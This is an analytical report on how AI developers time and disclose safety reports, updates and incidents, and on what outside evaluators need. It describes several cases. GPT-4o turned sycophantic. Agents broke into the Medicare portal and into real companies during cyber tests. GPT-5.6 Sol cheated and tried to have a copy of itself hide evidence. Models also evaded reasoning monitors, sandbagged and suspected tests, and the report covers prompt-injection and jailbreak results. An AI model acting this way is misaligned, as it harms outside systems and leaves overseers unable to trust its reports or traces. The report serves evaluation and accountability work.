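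Coverage also depends on what counts as a report. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and added an appendix about two less capable models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. Coverage of the three models is 100% if an appendix counts as a report, but 33% if every model needs its own card. Counting appendices seems reasonable when the models share training methods and safeguards, since a separate card would mostly repeat the first one. But readers need to be able to tell which of the original results apply to each new model.

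Releases are easier to count for models that developers offer through an API, which other companies use to build the models into their own software. Customers have to specify which model they want, so anyone can collect the names and note when each one first appears. An outsider with such a list wouldn't have to accept the developer's view of which releases were important.

These measures fit Character.AI and Luka badly. Their customers choose an app and a character, and either company can change the model, the character's instructions or the filters without announcing a release. Without release dates, outsiders can't measure how late a report is or count how many releases lack one. Regular, dated reports on the whole app would probably suit these products better than a card for each model.

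### How staged releases change the answer

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave trusted partners a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models and published a system card the same day. It released the models broadly on 9 July, and OpenAI published another card for that launch. The lag depends on which launch and which card one chooses:

| | Counted from the preview, 26 June | Counted from the broad release, 9 July |
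|---|---|---|
| Preview card, 26 June | 0 days | −13 days |
| Broad-release card, 9 July | 13 days | 0 days |

So OpenAI was thirteen days early, on time or thirteen days late, depending on how one counts. The fairest test is probably what each group could read when it got access. By that standard OpenAI was on time twice, but the partners had less information. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* promised a larger set of evaluation results when OpenAI made the model broadly available.

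The order gave everyone else almost two weeks to read about the models before they could use them. METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol's record rate of cheating also came out in June. But most outside evaluators couldn't check the preview card then, because they had no access to the models. OpenAI disliked the arrangement, arguing that it keeps good tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It called the limited preview a short-term step while it worked with the US administration on a process for future releases.

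Consumers can also be the last to get a new model. According to Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance*, subscribers could use that model in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but not yet in ordinary chat. A safety report published after that launch would be late for a software company using Codex, but could still be early for a parent worried about what a child might see in ChatGPT.

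### Releases in 2026

The table counts from the first release to customers, including limited previews.

| Model | Release | First report | Lag | Known outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 26 June (preview) | 26 June | 0 days | METR tested Sol |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 1 September | 0 days | An outside partner tested Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards |
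| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September (selected customers) | 3 September | 0 days | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 22 September | 0 days | METR and Frontier Design |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Astra's launch was also staged. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announces the release on 3 September, the same date as the system card. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got the model before it was broadly available. The card was therefore on time for those customers and came out slightly before other users got access.

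Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems withstand attack, tried to hijack Astra with instructions hidden in material the model would read while working. It used 1,810 attacks it had collected earlier. With 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated a success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This result from a named outsider is substantial, but OpenAI reported it, and it covers only one kind of attack. An entry in the last column of the table can mean anything from one such test to a broad review of the model.

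The sample is too small and too favourable to represent the industry, because it covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish more than most of their competitors. Comparable dates have not been established for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, xAI's Grok 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Mistral Large 4, but that is not evidence that those companies published either late or on time. The table does show that a developer can publish a long report on the day it launches a leading model, even when it launches two of them three weeks apart, as Anthropic did in September.

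### The disputes of 2025

Companies were less punctual in 2025, and three launches that spring and summer drew much of the criticism.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to outside users on 25 March 2025 and published a model card on 16 April. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available, which happened on 17 June. The card was 22 days late if it was due at first outside use, and 62 days early if it was due at general availability.

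Google was offering Gemini 2.5 Pro to people with free accounts within a week of launch, so calling it experimental did not reduce the number of people exposed to it. Google's explanation would be a good one for a small trial, because a developer may change a model after early feedback and a report on a version that few people use could soon be out of date. But a developer can publish a report on an unfinished model and mark it with a date, as OpenAI did for the GPT-5.6 preview a year later. The White House commitments cover "public releases" without an exception for experimental ones. They probably covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google presented it as its most intelligent model and as better than its rivals' models on leading benchmarks.

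OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was not at the frontier. This is a more defensible reading of the White House commitments, because both versions exclude models that don't beat the relevant leading model, and OpenAI already offered a stronger reasoning model. The July version would cover GPT-4.1 only if it is taken to mean the frontier of 2023.

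It is a weaker argument about safety, because a less capable model isn't necessarily better behaved. The Astra system card has an example. OpenAI gave four models office tasks designed to tempt them into mistakes such as making unauthorised payments or leaking data:

| Model | Harmful outcomes without a policy on when to ask the user | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of its family | 19.7% | 7.2% |
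| GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, a newer and stronger flagship | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra is the most capable of the four and did best. Luna did slightly worse than Sol without the policy and slightly better with it. This is one deliberately difficult test, and for biological weapons the more capable model is usually the greater worry. But for harms of this kind, someone choosing Luna would have needed Luna's own results to know how safe it was, because they couldn't have worked that out from its place in the range.

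xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. Its model card is dated 20 August, a lag of 42 days. xAI could hardly have used Google's or OpenAI's explanation, since it had promoted Grok 4 as the most intelligent model in the world. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, some results existed when the model came out, and the delay in publishing them is harder to justify. Outsiders had no way to judge the tests until the card appeared.

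These three cases don't show how common late reports were, because critics naturally picked out the worst launches.

### Where companies draw the line between major and minor releases

A company can also argue that a release is only a minor update and that the previous report still applies. This can be reasonable, because developers adjust their models often and a small change, such as one in tone, doesn't need a long new report. But the same company has a commercial reason to tell customers that the release is a major improvement.

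OpenAI has sometimes reported on updates anyway. Its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* covers changes to models released only a month or two earlier. OpenAI kept the safeguards it had described in the July card and judged that the updated models did not reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. It also published its first dedicated tests of how models behave with users under 18. Those test results are closer to what the senators had asked for than much of what is in the flagship models' cards, and the public would not have seen them if OpenAI had considered the update too small to report.

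GPT-6.1 Sol, launched on 29 September (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, Android Authority), is a harder case. In *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, OpenAI calls the model "an upgrade to GPT‑6 Sol", which sounds minor, but also says it nearly matches Astra at agentic coding, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of the price. Business Today reports that it more than doubled GPT-6 Sol's score on a test of scientific research and equalled Astra's on a coding test.

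Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. GPT-6.1 Sol codes almost as well, so an evaluator would want to know how close it comes to that level and which of Astra's safeguards it has. Good coding scores don't show this, since a model can write software well without being able to find new security flaws. The launch page has a section on safe deployment, and Business Today mentions that the model made no attempt to bypass an automated safety review in tests. On launch day, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about dots, its new always-on agents. The card's change log has no entry for GPT-6.1 Sol, although OpenAI may have covered it in a separate card.

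The White House commitments probably did not require OpenAI to report on GPT-6.1 Sol, because OpenAI's Astra was stronger and already on the market. That seems a poor result, since Sol's low price is likely to bring it many more users than Astra. Warner described this problem in 2023.

Version numbers don't help much either in deciding which releases need a new report. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was a ".1" release too, and it shares a card of over 200 pages with Mythos 5.1. It would make more sense to decide by what has changed. If the new version can do something the old tests were meant to rule out, or has different filters, the old report no longer describes it. For everything else, a developer could publish a short note that lists which earlier results still apply and why. The note would take little work, and it would let outsiders challenge the claim that a change was minor.

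### What the scored studies measure

Several groups have graded companies on their openness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of the promises to the White House, scoring all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had met. They counted only information available by the end of 2024.

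OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%. Apple, which had joined a year after most of the others, scored lowest, with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. On public reporting, every company earned the point for describing what its model could do, which also serves as marketing, but even OpenAI missed the points for reporting limitations and appropriate uses.

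A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments under which companies promised to publish anything about their compliance. A company might protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) very carefully and still score zero because it keeps the details secret. High scores can be misleading too. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated media, which raised the average on that commitment from 83.9% among the eight companies that do make them to 92.2% overall. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

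The scoring also involved considerable judgement. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. They would have agreed on about half by chance if both awarded points about as often as the final average suggests. Allowing for this, they achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Most statisticians would call that moderate agreement, though Wang and colleagues describe the 75.6% as substantial. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled the final scores. A gap of a few points between two companies means little, but the 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is very unlikely to come from scoring errors.

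The study's main weakness as a test of the senators' complaint is that it doesn't measure lateness. A report published six months after the model would earn the same points as one published on release day, if both appeared before 2025. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked only at each company's flagship, so a developer would lose no points for reporting on its flagship and ignoring its other models.

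The Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 is broader, with 100 indicators covering how a company builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. It is very probably the study NBC News mentioned in its story on the letters, in which researchers at four universities found that transparency had declined since 2024. The average score fell from 58 points to about 40. Part of the fall may be due to the method, because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies, including xAI, which shared the lowest score of 14. Comparing only the companies and indicators that appear in both years would better show how much behaviour changed.

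IBM came first in that index with 95 points, while the large developers of frontier models finished in the middle. Among the White House signatories, IBM had scored 53.3%, exactly the average and far behind OpenAI. The rankings differ because they use different indicators. The index gives considerable weight to training data and computing power, and a company can be very open about both while disclosing little about biological weapons or self-harm.

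In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of the same month, eight reviewers graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. The grades cover safety practices and plans as well as publications, so they are closer to what a reader worried about safety wants to know. But a single letter grade can't show whether a company lost marks for publishing late or for testing badly.

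Scores for publishing are still useful for checking whether companies kept a promise to publish, but they don't measure whether the tests were good, the results were true or the model was safe to release.

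## What do companies disclose after a model is released?

A safety report describes a model as it was when the developer finished testing it, but the developer then keeps changing the product, usually under the same name. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its May 2024 launch, all focused on personality and helpfulness. It says it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", which leaves out most updates of this kind. By April 2025, the GPT-4o system card described a version that ChatGPT no longer ran.

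### What a change does to the old test results

Further training has the widest effect because it produces a new checkpoint, while every result in the report comes from the old one. Most scores probably change little, but readers can't tell which ones changed until someone repeats the tests.

Developers can also change the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This doesn't change the model's knowledge, so earlier results on dangerous abilities should roughly hold, but results on tone, refusals and personal advice may not. If a developer changes a filter, only the tests it ran without filters still hold. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters, it gave the public access to more of the model's existing knowledge of biology.

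A model that could do little damage in a closed test may do more with a browser or an email account, so earlier test results for agents show only the minimum damage they could do with new tools. Even a memory feature can affect a model's behavior. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made its flattery worse.

A new age check doesn't invalidate earlier tests of the model, but it changes which users get which version. If the check mistakes one in ten 14-year-olds for adults, those children get the adult version, so good results for the teenage version don't apply to them.

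A report can also turn out to be wrong even though the product hasn't changed. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some cybersecurity tests it had believed were offline were connected to the internet. The results of those tests need to be rechecked, because a model with internet access might find help that the testers didn't intend it to have.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

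The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this kind of training, the developer's software scores the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give answers that score well. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so a developer that tests changes one at a time can miss their combined effect.

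Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released the update because its automated tests looked good and a small sample of users liked it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, which turned out to be the problem, so a system card published that week would probably have reported good results too.

Better release notes might still have helped outsiders know where to look. OpenAI admits that it didn't announce the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its notes contained too little about the changes. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt, which he compared with the prompt after the rollback. But the comparison could only reveal changes in the instructions, and OpenAI later attributed the problem mostly to training.

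OpenAI published that later account on 2 May. In *2nd May 2025*, a link post on his blog, Willison (2025) recalled criticising OpenAI's first explanation as "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. In the second account, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, and block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the usual metrics looked good.

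OpenAI did change some of its practices. Later that May, it opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results that it said it would keep updating. Its card for GPT-5 in August 2025 included tests for sycophancy. On 27 October, it published an addendum that compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model, dated 15 August and 3 October, on conversations about mental health and emotional reliance. The dates let readers tell which version each result described, but the newer version had reached users 24 days before the addendum came out.

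### Can a reader tell what changed, and when?

OpenAI has disclosed updates inconsistently since then. It published new tests with its August 2026 updates to the GPT-5.6 models, but the Astra card's change log had no entry for GPT-6.1 Sol. A reader who wants a model's full history may have to check the release notes, the card, its appendices and the hub. The hub is convenient for the latest figures, but if OpenAI replaces an old figure, a reader needs a saved copy of the earlier page to see the trend.

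Anthropic makes it easier to trace changes to its documents. The changelogs in its cards give the date of each correction, including the reworded promise in the Opus 4.6 card. In August 2024 it began publishing dated copies of the system prompts used in its Claude apps, so people can read them without tricking the model into revealing them. The published prompts don't cover products that other companies build on Claude. Anthropic's periodic risk reports can cover changes between launches, but readers still have to work out which changes affect a given model's card.

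The evidence on Google is thinner and less favourable. In May 2025, Google redirected the version name for its March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ended in "03-25", to a newer model from May. It announced the change and told developers they didn't need to do anything. But a dated name normally identifies one fixed version. An evaluator who repeated a March test under the March name would have got the May model, and might have attributed any difference in the results to chance or a mistake in the test. Google's model cards gave the date of their last revision, but the date alone doesn't show what changed. The redirect is an old example and involved a preview, so it is weak evidence about Google's current practice.

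Readers can probably trace Anthropic's edits best, while OpenAI has published the clearest examples of new test results for an updated model. Each of the three developers decides which changes to record, and when no change is recorded, readers can't tell whether one was made.

### How long incidents went unreported

Users can notice a model update, but not an incident in a company's internal tests. The delay before the public finds out consists of a detection delay, from the event to its discovery, and a reporting delay, from discovery to disclosure. OpenAI took about three days to detect the GPT-4o problem, while millions of people were using the model. Three incidents or groups of incidents in 2026 took far longer to become known.

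The first involved an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. On 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia), it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review that began after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, to say it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records.

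The usual figure for the delay between the breach and the email is 84 days, as in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). That count uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. With both dates in either time zone, the delay is 83 days.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it had wanted to finish investigating before sending the agencies a full report, and conceded that it should have shared its early findings. That explanation fits poorly with the email, which was five paragraphs long and offered to supply the evidence later. OpenAI could probably have sent a similar email in August. It also sent the email to a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day. According to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом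 OpenAI*, assistant minister Andrew Charlton complained that incident reports should be timely, complete and properly addressed, and that OpenAI's was not. The government caused some of the later delay, since the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Anthropic reported its incidents much faster once it had looked for them. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by 24 July, the earliest from April. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's database and continued its attack after recognising that the company was real. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic notified the three organisations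 on 27 July, but had reached only two of them when it published its account on 30 July.

Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environments, had left internet access on even though the models had been told there was none. It called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment. That reasonably describes the cause, but it is less convincing as an account of Opus 4.7's behaviour, and Anthropic itself judged that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have.

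Google used the same contractor and had a similar problem. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in public. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

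Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* gives Google's reasons for not disclosing the breaches publicly. Google said that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it detected that the target was real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security flaws and report them to the companies affected. Google had told the three companies and the federal authorities about the breaches. But unlike companies that run bug bounties, these three had not invited the testing. Google also didn't name the model, so readers can't connect the incident with any safety report.

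| | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice for those affected | Discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | up to 54 days | at least 29 days | about 6 weeks |
| Anthropic, earliest incident | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 6 days |
| Google, Gemini breaches | 57 to 91 days | not public | 49 to 53 days |

The table gives ranges where the companies gave dates only by month. The Google row is also based on the assumption that Irregular learned of the fault from Anthropic on 27 July, as Anthropic's account implies, and told Google by the end of July.

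In all three cases, more time passed before the developer or its contractor discovered the event than a prompt-reporting rule could have saved. If OpenAI had told Australia within 48 hours of 12 August, the government would have learned of the breach 27 days sooner, but still eight weeks after it happened. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a slight reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic already had the records it needed and found the incidents within two days once it searched them, so requiring companies to review test logs regularly might achieve more than shortening the deadline.

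The sequence also supports the senators' claim that disclosure helps others to assess risk. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, Anthropic alerted Irregular, and Irregular alerted other developers. However, the rival and the contractor that used the information had their own logs to search. An evaluator without access to such logs could have done much less with the same information.

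### The costs of early disclosure

An early public notice can expose a weakness before its owner has fixed it. Services Australia didn't confirm the flaw in its portal until 15 September, five days after OpenAI's email, and a detailed public description before then would have let readers try the same attack. According to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026), the minister for cyber security, Tony Burke, said AI had cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, it is a reason to keep an open flaw out of the news, as OpenAI did, and to tell its owner immediately, which OpenAI did not do.

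A company can also publish most of an account and withhold the parts that would hurt the victims. Anthropic didn't name the three organisations and withheld most of the transcripts to protect them, but it promised to release one transcript with light redactions. It was also discussing a review that would give METR access to all the transcripts.

First accounts are often wrong or incomplete. Anthropic corrected the name of an evaluation four days after its disclosure. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* notes that OpenAI later revealed a May breach of RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, which preceded the Hugging Face attack. But these errors and gaps seem less harmful than weeks of silence, especially if the company dates its corrections. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, took the same view, telling an Australian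 parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform "even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. OpenAI seems to have acted on this. It alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

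Companies that report incidents get blamed for them, while companies that stay silent avoid blame. In mid-September, ten members of the US House of Representatives called for legislation, citing recent disclosures by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Google had by then known about its own breaches for weeks but did not confirm them until a few days later. The members wrote that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents", and Google's silence supported their point. Requiring every developer to report would remove much of the disadvantage of disclosing, which may be one reason OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting.

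### Which changes should trigger a test or a notice?

No existing proposal covers every kind of change. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, the senators ask companies to disclose new developments "as they relate to security and user safety", but don't specify how large a development must be to warrant disclosure or how soon companies must disclose it. For each change, the table lists a response that would keep the original report usable, along with the nearest existing proposal.

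| Change or discovery | Useful response | Nearest proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Repeat the main safety tests and name the new checkpoint | OpenAI's 2025 promise to announce updates and explain their known limitations |
| New system prompt or filter | Repeat the tests that ran with safeguards on, and publish a dated note | The senators' request for current information on safeguards |
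| New tool or memory feature | Repeat the agent tests with the feature on | Only the senators' general request |
| New age check | Publish its error rates for each age group | Torney's request for the accuracy of age estimation |
| Flaw in a published test | Correct the report and list the affected results | The G7 code's call to keep reports up to date |
| Unauthorised access to an outside system | Tell the owner immediately, and the public once the flaw is closed | The Australian government's plan for mandatory incident reports |

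Developers make too many small changes to repeat a two-hundred-page set of tests each time. They could instead run a fixed, private set of prompts after every change and publish a note whenever the results moved by more than chance would explain. The set would have to be fairly large, because a fall from 990 to 970 safe answers in 1,000 is very unlikely to be chance, but a fall from 99 to 97 in 100 could easily be. Such a set would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery unless someone had thought to include prompts that tested for it, so developers would also need to add prompts when users or expert testers noticed something odd.

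Incidents need a different kind of trigger for disclosure. Stanciuc reports that the Australian review wants AI firms to report when their systems are hacked or act in ways they were not built to. The second condition is very broad, because models often do unintended things, most of them trivial. A trigger based on harm would be too narrow, since Google used the absence of harm to justify its silence. Unauthorised access to someone else's system is easier to recognise than unintended behaviour or harm, and a trigger based on it would have covered the Medicare portal incident, Anthropic's three incidents and all three Gemini breaches.

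## What do outside evaluators need from the company?

Anthropic had its own test logs to search after the Hugging Face attack, but outside evaluators rarely do. How they can use a disclosure depends largely on what else the company has given them, and some get far more than others.

### Who the evaluators are and what they can see

A few organisations regularly test models before release or under conditions unavailable to customers. METR mainly studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research tests models for deception. The UK's AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

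Academics, consumer groups and journalists usually have access only to the public product and the public documents. For some questions, this access is more useful. A consumer group that opens an account as a 14-year-old tests the persona, the filters and the age check together, as a child would encounter them. The group would learn very little from AISI's cyber tests, because AISI runs some of them with the developer's filters off and the internet connected, which AISI itself describes as unlike the way the public gets these models.

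| Access | What it lets an evaluator do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Test what customers get, filters included | A consumer group using a companion app as a teenager |
| Model without filters | Measure abilities that the filters would hide | AISI's cyber tests |
| Unedited reasoning | Look for deception, or for signs that the model recognises a test | METR's and Apollo's tests of OpenAI models since GPT-5 |
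| Model weights | Retrain the model and examine its internal activity | Anyone who downloads a DeepSeek model |
| Company records and staff | Check how the company trained, used and monitored the model | A METR employee's three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring |

Evaluators without special access get nearly everything they know about how a model was made and tested from published reports. METR relies on these reports less because it can ask the developer questions directly. But its conclusions can then rest on answers that it can't check and sometimes can't publish.

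### Choosing and running a test

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, is a useful example because METR listed what it had accepted without verifying.

METR chose to examine two risks that could come before an AI takeover: models that speed up AI research more than tenfold, and models that can get hold of computing power and keep themselves running without people. It left out misuse, persuasion and the model's alignment, as well as sabotage of the developer's own work, the last partly because a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with OpenAI. Tests can show that a model has a skill, but only the company knows what its staff use the model for and what they have already seen go wrong. Without that information, an evaluator could spend two weeks on an unlikely danger and miss one that employees see every day.

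At this step, too, a system card is most useful to evaluators with public access. If it lists the developer's tests, they can see what the developer skipped and test that themselves.

METR then needed to know which version of the model it had. It received a first checkpoint on 4 November and reported on the 19th. It ran some of its checks on an earlier checkpoint than the one it used for its main result. With enough runs, testing can show that two versions behave differently, but not which one the company will sell, so readers may apply the result to a model that nobody tested. OpenAI reduced this risk in June 2026 by giving METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol.

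METR next had to consider elicitation, or how to get the model's best performance. It allowed each attempt up to 32 million tokens, its highest limit until then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried the harness from OpenAI's own product, Codex. A harness is the program that gives a model tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry. In a rough comparison, the model's time horizon was below one hour with the Codex harness, instead of about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's. So outside evaluators don't always get less out of a model than the company does. But METR could not tell from its tests whether OpenAI had something better that it hadn't shared.

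An evaluator who misses a better method will underestimate the model's capability, perhaps by a lot. In one of AISI's cyber tests, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses this case to argue that a score is a lower bound if performance is still rising with the budget. In the playbook, OpenAI also commits to giving evaluators specific advice on getting the most out of its models.

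Evaluators can make the opposite mistake if the model has trained on the test. Sometimes a model reproduces details of a task it has not yet worked on, which shows that it trained on the task, but only the developer can search the training data. Evaluators usually have to send even private tasks through the developer's servers, so they also need a promise that the developer won't train on them.

### Reading the model's reasoning

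METR also had to work out whether the model was underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that sandbags would look safer than it is. Evaluators can't tell this from the score, so they read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, known as its chain of thought or reasoning trace.

Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI describes in the playbook, shows how much the reasoning trace can add. Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its deployment. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, so an evaluator who saw only the answers would have found no problem. But the reasoning in 52% of those runs had moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of the comparison runs.

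To rely on a reasoning trace, an evaluator needs to know that it is complete and that training hasn't distorted it. Chatbots often show users only a summary of the reasoning, so most outsiders can't run this kind of test. OpenAI gave METR the raw version for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a raw trace can mislead if the developer scored the reasoning as well as the answers during training. A model that loses points for writing about cheating may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and stop writing about it. The trace would look equally clean in both cases, and only the developer knows what it scored.

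GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. In June, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the behaviour, reported it and refrained from training against the chain of thought. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

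In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's next flagship, Astra, received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's system card. But in its safety overview that month, OpenAI also wrote that models of Astra's class could, under adversarial conditions, evade the monitors that read their reasoning. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, and a model that can do this on request may never do it unprompted. OpenAI had also seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and it thought the risk might largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

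The fall in flags may well be a real improvement, but if the monitors that raised the flags rely on the model's reasoning, a low count is weaker evidence for Astra than it was for its predecessor. No outsider with the ordinary product could have discovered this. By publishing it, OpenAI gave evaluators a good reason to put less weight on Astra's traces and to look for other evidence, such as records of what the model did. The senators' claim fits this case well.

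### Judging the safeguards

A low score on a dangerous task can mean that the model lacks the ability or that a filter stopped it. Evaluators can't reliably tell which unless they know what safeguards were on, and ideally they should test the model with and without them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version alongside the final one. AISI can switch off developers' cyber filters because the companies treat it as a trusted testing partner.

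AISI published a test of Astra under such conditions on 28 September 2026. It reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. When OpenAI released Astra earlier that month, it wrote that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI averaged over many kinds of task and AISI looked at one. But someone who read only OpenAI's summary would not have expected AISI's result, which an evaluator could not have produced with access to only the public product.

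AISI's result doesn't show how often the finished product would let such an attack through. That depends on the filters and on measures such as account monitoring and bans, which only the company can see in full. Skilled outsiders can test the filters. AISI's experts found one jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and they used Codex to build a harness that applied it repeatedly. A less skilled tester might have tried a few obvious prompts and concluded that the filters worked.

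### What METR took on trust

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lists OpenAI's assurances and the assumptions they supported. METR assumed the assurances were true without independently verifying them. The table gives the main assurances and the mistake that would follow if each were false.

| What OpenAI told METR | What METR used it for | Mistake if untrue |
|---|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities | Treating the test score as a fair measure | METR would underestimate the model |
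| It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Reading the traces for signs of sandbagging | A clean trace would mean little |
| It had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | Ruling out much better results with another setup | METR would underestimate the model |
| It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | Judging that the model had no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage evidence | METR would miss a route to harm |
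| Confidential information about METR's assumptions | Setting a 20-hour upper bound on the time horizon of OpenAI's models over the next six months | The forecast could be too low |

METR could partly check some of these, for example by trying other harnesses and comparing its results with earlier trends. It had no comparable way to check how OpenAI had trained the model. METR wrote that its evidence on sandbagging was weak and that it was less confident about this than it would like to be.

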